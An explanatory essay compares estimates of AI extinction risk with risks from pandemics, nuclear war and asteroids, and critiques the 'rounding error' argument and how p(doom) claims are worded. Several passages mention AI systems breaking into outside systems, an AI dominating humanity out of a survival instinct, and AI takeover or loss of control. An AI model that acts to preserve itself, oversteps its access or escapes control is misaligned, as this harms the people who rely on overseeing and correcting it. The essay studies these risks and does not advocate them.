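# Comparing the risk of AI catastrophe with other emergencies: the "rounding error" argument and its critics

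## The "rounding error" claim and how it is built

The "rounding error" claim is an argument for prioritizing one problem over another because the second is so much smaller that leaving it out would hardly change the total. In debates about artificial intelligence, the larger problem is usually existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and the smaller one is usually global poverty. The phrase entered the debate through Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), journalist Dylan Matthews's report on Effective Altruism Global, a conference held on Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from July 31 to August 2 that year. Matthews wrote that the computer scientists there had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was computer science research aimed at heading off an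 AI catastrophe. "Multiple attendees" told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

Effective altruists try to work out, from evidence and reasoning, how to help others as much as possible with the money and time they have. Matthews told the movement's history in a second Vox article in 2022. In New York, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had both worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. In Oxford, the philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill in 2009 started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. Ord had seen a comparison of public health projects in which the best were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst, so that $50,000 spent on the best would save ten times as many years of life as $50 million spent on the worst. People who take such ratios seriously will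 come to see some worthy projects as negligible beside others. The attendees Matthews heard in 2015 compared whole causes in the same way.

At the same conference, the software engineer Jeff Kaufman made the case for working on global poverty. *Why Global Poverty?* (Kaufman 2015), the text of his talk, listed the main rival causes as existential risk, animal suffering and the growth of the movement itself. His argument was mostly about cost. Britain's National Health Service would pay about $50,000 for a year of healthy life, and the US Environmental Protection Agency would accept costs of up to $9.1 million to prevent one death. GiveWell's rough estimates at the time were $2,300 per life saved for bednets against malaria and $75 per year of healthy life for deworming tablets. Work on poverty therefore offered some of the cheapest known ways to save a life, and the "rounding error" claim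 was that even these hardly counted.

Matthews explained the attendees' reasoning in a passage that Boing Boing (2015) reprinted. They thought extinction would prevent so many future lives (as many as 10^52, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate) that even a tiny reduction in the risk would outweigh almost any benefit to people alive today.

Members of the movement answered him the same year. They wrote that effective altruism was still a "big tent" and that those who put AI first were a minority within it. They called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of poor people. They also argued that relieving poverty matters even to someone who cares mainly about the long term, because people who escape hunger and disease get more schooling and earn more, which also benefits later generations. A survey from that November, .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, supports their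 claim that the AI-first group was a minority. It found that 37 percent of respondents who considered themselves effective altruists named poverty as the top priority, while 9.4 percent named the next most popular choice, research into which causes to prioritise. The team recruited respondents wherever it could find them, so the percentages may not hold for the whole movement, but the gap is wide.

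The gap between AI risks and global health and poverty has since closed. *EA Survey 2024*, by Pedersen and Moss, found the two tied as the top cause among about 1,850 responses, with 35 percent of respondents rating AI a top priority and 30 percent rating health and poverty one. When respondents divided the movement's resources between broad groups of causes, they gave on average about 37 percent to near-term work for humans and about 35 percent to work on the long-term future, which included global catastrophic risks. The most engaged members gave more to the long term than the less engaged did (38.9 percent against 29.7 percent). Even they gave nearly 30 percent to near-term human causes, which is hard to reconcile with the view that poverty is a rounding error.

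### Expected value and the four premises

The argument uses expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a phone has a 10 percent chance of breaking this year and a repair costs $200. The expected cost is $20. A protective case that lowers the chance to 4 percent reduces the expected cost to $8, so the case is worth $12 to its owner, who would gain by buying it at $10 but not at $15. Whether to buy the case depends on how much it changes the probability of a break, multiplied by the repair cost and compared with the case's price, rather than on the total size of the danger.

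With extinction in place of the broken phone, the argument needs four premises:

1. The loss would be vast.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Effort can reduce that probability.
4. People should rank their options by expected value.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He writes that if they can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is one thousandth of a world population of more than eight billion. The figure includes only people already born, so this version of the argument does not depend on the future lives that Bostrom counts.

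The "rounding error" claim depends on whether AI work reduces the risk of catastrophe, and also on how much that reduction costs. At $2,300 a life, saving eight million people with bednets would cost about $18 billion. (That was GiveWell's figure for 2015, and it would not hold for so large a sum.) By this count, AI work does more good per dollar than bednets only if cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs less than $18 billion. Someone who rounds to the nearest whole percent drops any item below half a percent of the total, so for bednets to be a rounding error, AI work would have to do about 200 times as much good per dollar. The same cut in risk would then have to cost less than about $92 million, and nobody has shown whether it would.

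The argument depends on all four premises. The first, which looks the safest because nobody disputes that extinction would be terrible, assumes that the disaster would cause extinction. Cyprus Mail's *Long-termism* (2022), a newspaper column on Ord's work, points out that humans are "quite hard to kill off" and that even a nuclear winter that starved most of the world would almost certainly leave some survivors. A reader who thinks the same of an AI disaster can expect an enormous death toll and still put it in the same class as a great war or plague. Testing the premise therefore requires specifying the outcome first, and then deciding whether to count future generations as well as living people.

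Most critics dispute the second premise. Some say the probability is low, at least for now. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that the danger must eventually be faced, but judges that systems capable of it are a long way off and gives priority to more urgent harms from AI. Its evidence was the models of mid-2025, so the argument would have to be made again for those of 2026. Other critics deny that anyone knows the probability. In September 2026, after extinction warnings from current and former Anthropic researchers had made headlines, Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quoted Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who said that such forecasts are "better understood as prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. Vermeer and his colleagues had themselves written that extinction threats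 "cannot be ruled out". His objection is compatible with a high probability as well as a low one, but it means that nobody has a number to use in the multiplication. Answering both kinds of critic requires comparing the estimates for AI with those for other dangers and asking how far each can be trusted.

Some advocates try to do without the second premise. According to the Vox report excerpted in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021), the common response at the conference was that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk still trumps global poverty, because so many future lives are at stake. The argument then depends entirely on the first and fourth premises, though it looks stronger because it no longer matters whether the odds are one in ten or one in a trillion. Matthews objected that the same reasoning would oblige people to pay a wizard who demanded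 $10 to avert the end of the world.

In 2015, Kaufman doubted the third premise. He granted that very few people were working on AI risk, which usually means that one more person can achieve a lot, but he saw no way to find out whether the work was succeeding. Researchers might prove theorems they believed a safe AI would require, and other mathematicians might admire the proofs, but the work would seem to be going well even if that belief was wrong. A bednet charity, by contrast, can run an experiment. In his 2022 article, Matthews raised a worse possibility, that the work might increase the risk. Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement, had granted $30 million to the AI company OpenAI in 2017 to help with safety research, and he thought the money might simply have sped up the technology.

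The fourth premise concerns how to choose, and a person can reject it while accepting every number. Plenty of people would pay $30 to insure the phone against a loss whose expected cost is $20, because they prefer a small certain cost to a larger uncertain one. Effective altruists are also divided. In the 2024 survey, respondents were on average comfortable with supporting projects with a low probability of success and a high impact, but neutral about being roughly risk-neutral if that raised the odds of achieving nothing. Better forecasts of AI would not settle how much weight to give a small probability of an enormous loss, which is a question for decision theory.

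Matthews's change of mind shows why it helps to consider the premises separately. In 2015, by his later account, he found the idea of a superintelligent AI ridiculous, which meant rejecting the second premise. By 2022 he thought AI safety "an urgent, important problem" but was much less confident that anyone had a workable strategy. His objection had shifted to the third premise, and he was still donating to bednets. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong in 2015. Being right about the technology counts strongly in the AI camp's favour, but it does not show what an extra dollar will do.

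### Three claims of different strength

People who argue about AI and other emergencies often shift between three claims. The most modest is that AI is one global priority among several. The best-known version is the one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement gives no probability and does not rank the risks, so someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger could sign it. It also does not mention poverty, so someone who gives all her money to bednets could sign it too.

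A bolder claim is that AI is the largest risk. According to the Cyprus Mail column, Ord holds a version of this view, putting the total existential risk this century at around one in six and ranking AI as the most dangerous source. But AI could be the largest risk without the others being small enough to count as rounding errors.

The attendees who spoke to Matthews in 2015 made a still bolder claim, that the risk from AI is so large that other problems hardly count. Evidence for the weaker claims cannot establish this one. Hinton's signature, for example, does not show that poverty is negligible, because he did not sign a statement saying so. Critics make the reverse mistake when they show that the rounding error claim is extravagant and conclude that AI deserves no place among global priorities. Gowers takes the risk seriously without making any of the bolder claims. Climate change was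 his main worry until recently, and he says he is far too uncertain to press a particular view of the AI risk on anyone.

Some critics also claim that AI is the danger that hardly counts. Brookings cites a remark attributed to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, from about 2015, that worrying about existential risk from AI might be like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In September 2026, Broad and Metz interviewed Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, for *AI could possibly end humanity*. Asked to weigh an AI that escapes a laboratory and kills millions against a virus that does the same, Etzioni said it was "no contest" and that the virus was the worry. Both disasters in his comparison fall far short of extinction. The two dangers also overlap, since the same article reports the fear that AI could help unskilled but malicious people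 make viruses. Deaths from such an attack could be counted under either danger.

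## Fixing what is compared: outcomes, periods and wording

Two estimates of danger are comparable only if they refer to the same kind of event over the same period. Etzioni compared an escaped AI that kills millions with a virus that does the same, so he matched the event but not the period. Few public statements about AI meet even one of these requirements. Before comparing one with a figure for pandemics or nuclear war, a reader has to know what outcome the speaker means, by what date, under what conditions, and what would count as AI having caused it.

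The warnings of September 2026 are a good test case because three Anthropic researchers described what sounded like the same danger in different words. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. The Axios article *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted him as writing that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making an AI do what its makers intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His next sentence was "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic,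 wrote that developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years.

The sentence in Coxon's post about the end of the decade reports what other people believe. He later said, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, that he was only saying in public what researchers discuss privately. The sentence about other human activities is his own judgement. Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, objected that consulting Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change", as Business Today reported in *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. That objection applies to Coxon's own judgement but not to his report of what others believe, because he worked at both companies and is well placed to know what his colleagues think.

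### Outcomes and the meaning of p(doom)

Coxon and Hubinger both wrote about everyone dying. Marks's parenthesis covers more outcomes than that, which seems intentional, because he ended his thread by hoping that his research would reduce the chance of "these extinction-level bad outcomes".

Sebastian Benthall, who develops software for modelling societies of people, firms and AI agents, found the parenthesis in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* grimly funny. Benthall (2026) asked which outcomes are similarly bad to human extinction, and what anyone was even talking about. His complaint is fair, because readers cannot tell whether Marks would include a plague that kills half of humanity, a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, or a world that AI runs while people live on in comfort.

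The percentage a person gives can depend on which outcomes the question covers, even if her expectations stay the same. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 4 percent, and the chance that AI takes permanent control while most people survive at 6 percent. She would say 4 percent if asked about extinction, but 10 percent if asked about extinction or similarly bad outcomes. With eight billion people alive, a 4 percent chance of extinction means 320 million expected deaths. A journalist who mistook her 10 percent for an extinction estimate would calculate 800 million.

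There is a serious case for using the wider class of outcomes. Existential risk covers more than extinction because people who have lost all say over their future can no longer correct anything that goes wrong. If that loss is as bad as death, an estimate that left it out would understate the danger. AI Impacts, a group that surveys machine learning researchers, used a similar pairing in 2022 when it asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Unlike Marks's shorter version, this wording specifies that the other outcome must resemble extinction in permanence and severity. Marks's phrase is also more cautious than Coxon's in one respect, because a developer who expects an AI takeover to leave survivors could honestly endorse it.

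The defence still rests on a value judgement that many people would not share. Someone who counts lives lost has no reason to treat a takeover with few deaths as equal to extinction, and some people would not mind AI rule if the AI acted on human values. Giving separate numbers for extinction and permanent loss of control would suit both sides.

The same ambiguity affects p(doom), the industry's shorthand for such estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario. Some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* sets Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction beside a 25 percent estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's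 chief executive, that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is higher, but his outcome could include disasters that most people would survive, so he may well think extinction is less likely than Hinton does.

Comparisons between dangers go wrong in the same way. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has called p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", in a remark that Axios quotes, and this sounds like a flat contradiction of Coxon. But a nuclear holocaust might leave many survivors. If nuclear war had a 5 percent chance of happening and a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, and AI had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, then LeCun would be right that nuclear war is likelier and Coxon could still be right that AI is the greater threat to the species. (These numbers are invented for the example.)

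### Periods and conditions

A 10 percent risk within ten years is a much greater danger than a 10 percent risk by 2100. If the risk is the same every year, 10 percent over a decade is slightly more than 1 percent a year. The chance of surviving is then 0.9 for each decade and 0.9 to the power 7.4, or about 46 percent, for the 7.4 decades from September 2026 to the end of the century. The risk by 2100 is therefore about 54 percent. Under the same assumption, a 10 percent risk by 2100 means a risk of only about 1.4 percent in the first decade.

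The assumption of an even yearly risk may suit asteroids better than AI. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, often expect the danger to be greatest around the time it arrives. If little danger remained once humanity had come through that period, the total risk by 2100 might be barely above 10 percent. Converting Hubinger's ten-year figure into one for the century could therefore give 12 percent or 54 percent, so anyone who does it has to state the pattern of risk they assume. The result can't be below 10 percent, because the risk over a longer period includes the risk over a shorter one.

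The word "decade" caused confusion. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's 10 percent to Coxon and shortened the period by six years, although the summary below it reported both men correctly. If the yearly risk is constant, 10 percent by the end of 2030 means about 22 percent over ten years, so the headline roughly doubled Hubinger's estimate. Marks's "next few years" has no end date.

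Conditions can move a number just as far. Hubinger stated none, so his figure has to cover futures in which nobody builds superintelligence as well as futures in which somebody does. In a follow-up that International Business Times quoted in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he called the risk from current models "low" and said that his worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. If that is the only route to extinction, then

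overall risk = chance that somebody builds superintelligence × chance of extinction if somebody does.

If superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years, an overall extinction risk of 10 percent implies a 20 percent chance of extinction once it exists. If its chance of arriving is 25 percent, the same overall risk implies a 40 percent chance of extinction once it exists. Two people can therefore both say 10 percent while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is to arrive and how dangerous it would be.

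Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, stated the conditions for his forecast. In a post that Axios quoted, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and "If that happens then most people could die." Comparing this with Hubinger's figure requires a probability that companies will build such a system and a probability that alignment will not have improved by then. The outcomes also differ, since "most people" leaves survivors. The computer scientist Cal Newport could accept Christiano's conditional claim and still put the risk close to zero, because he argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to build superintelligence. He expects "cyber mayhem" from their work instead.

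Many forecasts also depend on what people choose to do. Coxon told the BBC that there was a strong chance of everyone dying "if we don't slow down", according to Business Today. He told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction", as International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. The two remarks are consistent, because the first concerns future systems on the present course and the second concerns the models of September 2026. If slowing down would help at all, an estimate for the present course must be higher than one that allows for a slowdown. The present course is hard to define, since both companies had already taken steps to pause some training while they investigated cases in which their models broke into outside systems.

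In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport complains mainly about the speakers' own conduct. He writes that company representatives were claiming to build what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction, and that they had declared "no interest in stopping". He is right to raise their conduct, which a percentage alone leaves out. Unlike a weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of a hurricane, the people who gave these warnings work for a company whose decisions affect the odds. A listener is therefore entitled to ask what the number would be if that company stopped.

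The word "threatened" is harder to justify. To threaten is to promise harm in order to get something, and none of the three did that. Marks wrote in a personal capacity rather than for Anthropic. He said in the same thread that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" and that he had signed an open letter to that end. Newport quoted only the opening point of the thread and changed "all humans" to "billions of people", which is a different outcome.

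Newport's second objection was that "AI" is far too broad a term. He suggested that Hubinger was really talking about one kind of software agent, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and then carries it out. The dangerous kind has hacking tools and few safety checks, and runs for days without supervision. Such a narrowly defined hazard would be easier to measure and regulate. But Hubinger's follow-up was about superintelligence, and Newport's next essay also described the employees' fear as a fear of superintelligence.

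The table sets out what the speakers specified. None of the rows contains everything that a comparison needs.

| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | By the end of the decade | None in his post; "if we don't slow down" in an interview | None |
| Hubinger | Death of all humans | Next ten years | None | More than 10% |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Next few years | None | None |
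| Christiano | Permanent loss of control; most people "could die" | None in the statement above | Superintelligence without more robust alignment | None |
| Hinton | Human extinction | None in Axios's account | None | 10–20% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None in Axios's account | None | 25% |

### Causes and double counting

Benthall applied a formula from risk analysis to the warnings, in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Hazard is the probability of a harmful event, exposure is the value of what it could affect, and vulnerability is how badly that would be harmed. In an extinction, the exposure is everyone alive at the time and, by Benthall's count, all the human life that would have followed until the sun burns out, but he could not identify the hazard. If AI helps somebody make a virus that kills everyone, he wrote, the direct hazard is the virus,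 and if a rogue AI sets off nuclear weapons, the direct hazard is the weapons. He thought it strange that the warnings had alarmed people about AI and not about low investment in epidemiology or slow nuclear disarmament.

His examples raise the same problem as Etzioni's comparison. An analyst who adds separate estimates for AI and for pandemics may double-count a pandemic made with AI's help. Suppose that over some period there is a 6 percent chance of a catastrophic pandemic in which AI plays no part, a 4 percent chance of one made with AI's help, and a 3 percent chance of some other AI catastrophe, and that at most one of these happens. A specialist in pandemics reports 10 percent and a specialist in AI reports 7 percent. Both are correct, but adding their estimates gives 17 percent when the true total is 13 percent.

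The ranking also depends on where the shared 4 points are counted. Pandemics rank above AI by 10 to 3 if the points are counted under pandemics, but AI ranks higher by 7 to 6 if they are counted under AI. A claim that one of these dangers is larger may therefore depend on how the shared points were classified. It is safest to report them on their own line.

Benthall also pointed out that a virus feasible with AI may be feasible without it, only later. If a quarter of the AI-assisted pandemics would have happened within the same period anyway, AI adds only 3 of the 4 percentage points of risk they represent. The smaller figure is the right measure of how much danger AI creates. Delaying such a virus would still help, because it would allow time to develop vaccines and build the public health institutions that Benthall wants.

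Filing a disaster under its direct hazard works well when a person uses AI as a tool, but less well for the danger Hinton described to the BBC that week. In Benthall's account, Hinton expected an AI to dominate humanity out of its own survival instinct, and told listeners who wondered what that would be like to "go ask a chicken". An AI with such a goal could try one weapon after another, and a stockpile of vaccines would block only one of them, so it makes more sense to name the AI as the cause. Benthall accepts that domination is a separate kind of loss, but he replies that humanity's vulnerability to it is a matter for social scientists, who can study how past attempts at domination fared, and not for people who test language models.

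### How wording changed the claims in the press and in surveys

Most people encountered the September statements second-hand, often with a word missing or added. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" to "10%". Hubinger's phrase sets a minimum, so someone who believes the risk is 60 percent could use it truthfully. The article's summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not stated. If there were an even chance of proper safeguards, and they removed the danger entirely, a 10 percent risk without them would be a 5 percent risk overall.

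Other changes affected which outcome was described. The opening sentence of Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* put the chance of AI "killing humans" at more than 10 percent. Taken literally, that would include a single death, though the article quoted Hubinger in full further down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, and The Next Web, in *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, omitted the parenthesis from Marks's sentence, which turned a claim about a class of outcomes into a claim about extinction alone. According to The Week's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), Coxon warned that the race "is accelerating towards human extinction", but he had written only that AI could kill everyone.

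The word "could" caused a subtler problem. Hubinger used it in one sentence and gave his percentage in the next, where "it" might refer to the killing or only to the possibility of it. The BBC report carried by Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) kept the word, giving a greater than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans". Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'*, merged the two sentences and presented the result as a direct quotation, though it also quoted his actual words and noted that the estimate was personal. Read strictly, the chance that AI could kill everyone is the chance that a system powerful enough to do so will exist. If that chance were 10 percent and such a system had a one in two chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 5 percent. The more natural reading is that Hubinger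 meant the chance of extinction itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, took him to mean "better than one in 10 odds on human extinction", and the Wall Street Journal explainer in Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* also called his figure an extinction risk.

The wording of a survey question can also change the reported risk. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, as Nolan reports, the typical machine learning researcher saw a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI and this causing such a disaster, the typical answer was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first. Perhaps mentioning a specific cause made disaster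 easier to imagine. If different people answered each version, some of the gap could also be due to chance. A writer can truthfully report either figure, and should quote the question along with the answer.

Nolan describes the survey's 10 percent as close to Hubinger's figure, but the similarity is a coincidence. Hubinger's figure was for extinction within ten years, while the survey's was for a wider class of outcomes over a period that the article does not give.

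### Making a claim comparable

A reader who meets a new percentage can put these questions to it:

1. Does the outcome include anything short of everyone's death, and if so, what?
2. When does the period begin and end?
3. Does the number assume that somebody builds superintelligence, or that companies and governments carry on as they are?
4. Where do pandemics and wars go if AI contributed to them?
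5. Is the number an estimate, a minimum or a range, and whose is it?

Clear answers let people find out where they disagree, but they do not make an estimate well founded. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that Hubinger's number has no evidence behind it, and he could make the same objection to a perfectly worded estimate.

Take Coxon's "No other human activity poses this level of danger." A version that can be compared might read:

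> If AI companies continue at their September 2026 pace, AI is more likely than any other human activity to cause the death of every human by the end of 2030. A pandemic or war counts as caused by AI only if it would not have happened without AI.

Coxon did not word the claim this way, and he might prefer a later date or a wider outcome, but this version would give his critics something definite to dispute. The AI researcher Gary Marcus takes AI-driven cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but, according to The Next Web, knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. He could therefore reject the claim because of the outcome it specifies. Someone who thinks nuclear war is far more likely than an AI disaster could still accept the claim, as long as she expects some people to survive the war.

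## Putting probabilities side by side: AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids

Risk estimates are easiest to compare when the same people estimate every hazard on the same terms. Toby Ord did this in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's long-term future, estimating the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe by 2120. He put AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, and asteroids and comets at 1 in a million. These figures are Ord's own rough judgements, and they cover more than extinction.

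The Forecasting Research Institute instead collected judgements from many people. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the two groups to talk, compete in teams for prizes and converge on good estimates, but they mostly failed to converge. Because the answers to the distant questions, such as those about 2100, won't be known for decades, the institute rewarded people on those questions for correctly predicting the other participants' answers.

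The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10 percent of the people alive at its start, which today would be over 800 million people. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The survey for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and covered catastrophes of the same size. Its figures are conditional on either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

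The table gives Ord's estimates and the median answers of the other groups. The 2022 figures come from three summaries that staff at the Forecasting Research Institute helped to write. Hadshar's covers AI and natural hazards, the institute's own covers nuclear weapons, and Williams's, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, covers pathogens. The all-cause totals are from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

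| Respondents and year | Outcome and period | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Natural pathogens | Other natural hazards | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 17% |
| Superforecasters (88; over 70 on pathogens), 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.05% | 9% |
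| Specialists (30 on AI, 13 on nuclear, 7 on pathogens), 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% | 0.85% | – | 20% |
| Superforecasters (88; over 70 on pathogens), 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.0043% | 1% |
| Specialists (29 on AI, 13 on nuclear, 7 on pathogens), 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 0.01% | – | 6% |
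| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% | – | – | – | – | – |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | – | – | – | – | 15% |

In the specialists' rows, the AI figures come from AI specialists and the nuclear figures from nuclear specialists, so the gap between 12 percent and 8 percent may reflect differences between the two groups as well as between the hazards. The specialists' all-cause totals are medians across specialists in every field. The superforecasters answered for every hazard, so their rows are a better guide to how the hazards rank. The pathogen figures are the weakest because only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and the institute had kept those questions out of the team discussions for fear that participants would give each other dangerous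 ideas.

### Why the order changes with the outcome

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Their figures for mass death therefore give some support to LeCun's remark that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, but their figures for extinction do not.

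The reversal comes from how likely they thought each kind of catastrophe was to end in extinction. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives about 18 percent for AI, just under 2 percent for nuclear weapons and about 0.2 percent for natural pathogens. These ratios are rough, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other, but the gaps between them are too wide for this to erase.

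Forecasters expected some people to survive a nuclear war because most of the bombs would probably fall in the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody has much reason to target the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. Hadshar reports that some forecasters applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. Others replied that an AI might use up resources that people need to live, or alter the planet to suit itself, for instance by cooling it. Living somewhere remote would not protect people from a change to the whole Earth.

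The specialists ranked AI as the greatest risk on both outcomes. Ord also ranked it first, but by a far larger margin. Hadshar is only partly right that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks. Both put the risk from nuclear war at ten or more times that from natural hazards, but Ord put AI at 100 times nuclear war, while the superforecasters' extinction figures give a ratio of five. They also disagree about whether engineered pandemics or nuclear war is the greater danger. Ord put engineered pandemics at 33 times the risk of nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord's broader outcome could explain some of the difference over AI, since people can lose control of their future without dying, but it is harder to see how it would explain the difference over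 pathogens.

Participants' spending priorities also differed from their ranking of the risks. Asked to divide an extra $10,000 among the hazards, both groups gave AI the largest share. But asked to divide $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on these hazards, superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second by the end of the tournament. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded at the time, but that nuclear risk deserved more in total.

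### How far apart the groups are

All these forecasters ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, with natural hazards far below it. They also agreed that some kind of catastrophe this century is a serious possibility, and the two 2022 groups put the probability at 9 and 20 percent.

The ratio between the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates varied widely from risk to risk. The specialists' median for a nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', and their median for an AI catastrophe was nearly six times as high. For extinction, the specialists' figure was about seven times as high for nuclear weapons and eight times as high for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute says experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, which is true in percentage points. By ratio, the widest gap was over extinction from engineered pathogens, where the specialists' figure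 was 100 times the superforecasters'.

Most of that factor of 100 comes from disagreement about how deadly such a pathogen could be. The groups' estimates of the chance that one would kill a tenth of humanity were within a factor of four. But given such a catastrophe, the biorisk experts' medians imply a one in three chance that almost nobody survives, while the superforecasters' imply one in 80. With only seven experts, replacing two or three could have moved the median a long way. The ranking of the dangers also depends on whose figures are used. Williams writes that every group considered biological risk the least likely of the three man-made dangers to cause extinction. The superforecasters' figures fit this, but the specialists' do not, because the biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens 1 percent and the nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 0.55 percent.

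Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons too, so some of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is in general. This is a reason to trust a person's ranking of the risks more than their individual estimates, since a gloomy or cheerful outlook shifts all the estimates together.

Part of the dispute over AI was about whether the technology would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or something that transforms the world as deeply. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and among the AI experts it rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. The gap between the groups narrowed only from a factor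 of nine to a factor of six, so most of the disagreement was about what such an AI would do.

### What the 2026 estimates add

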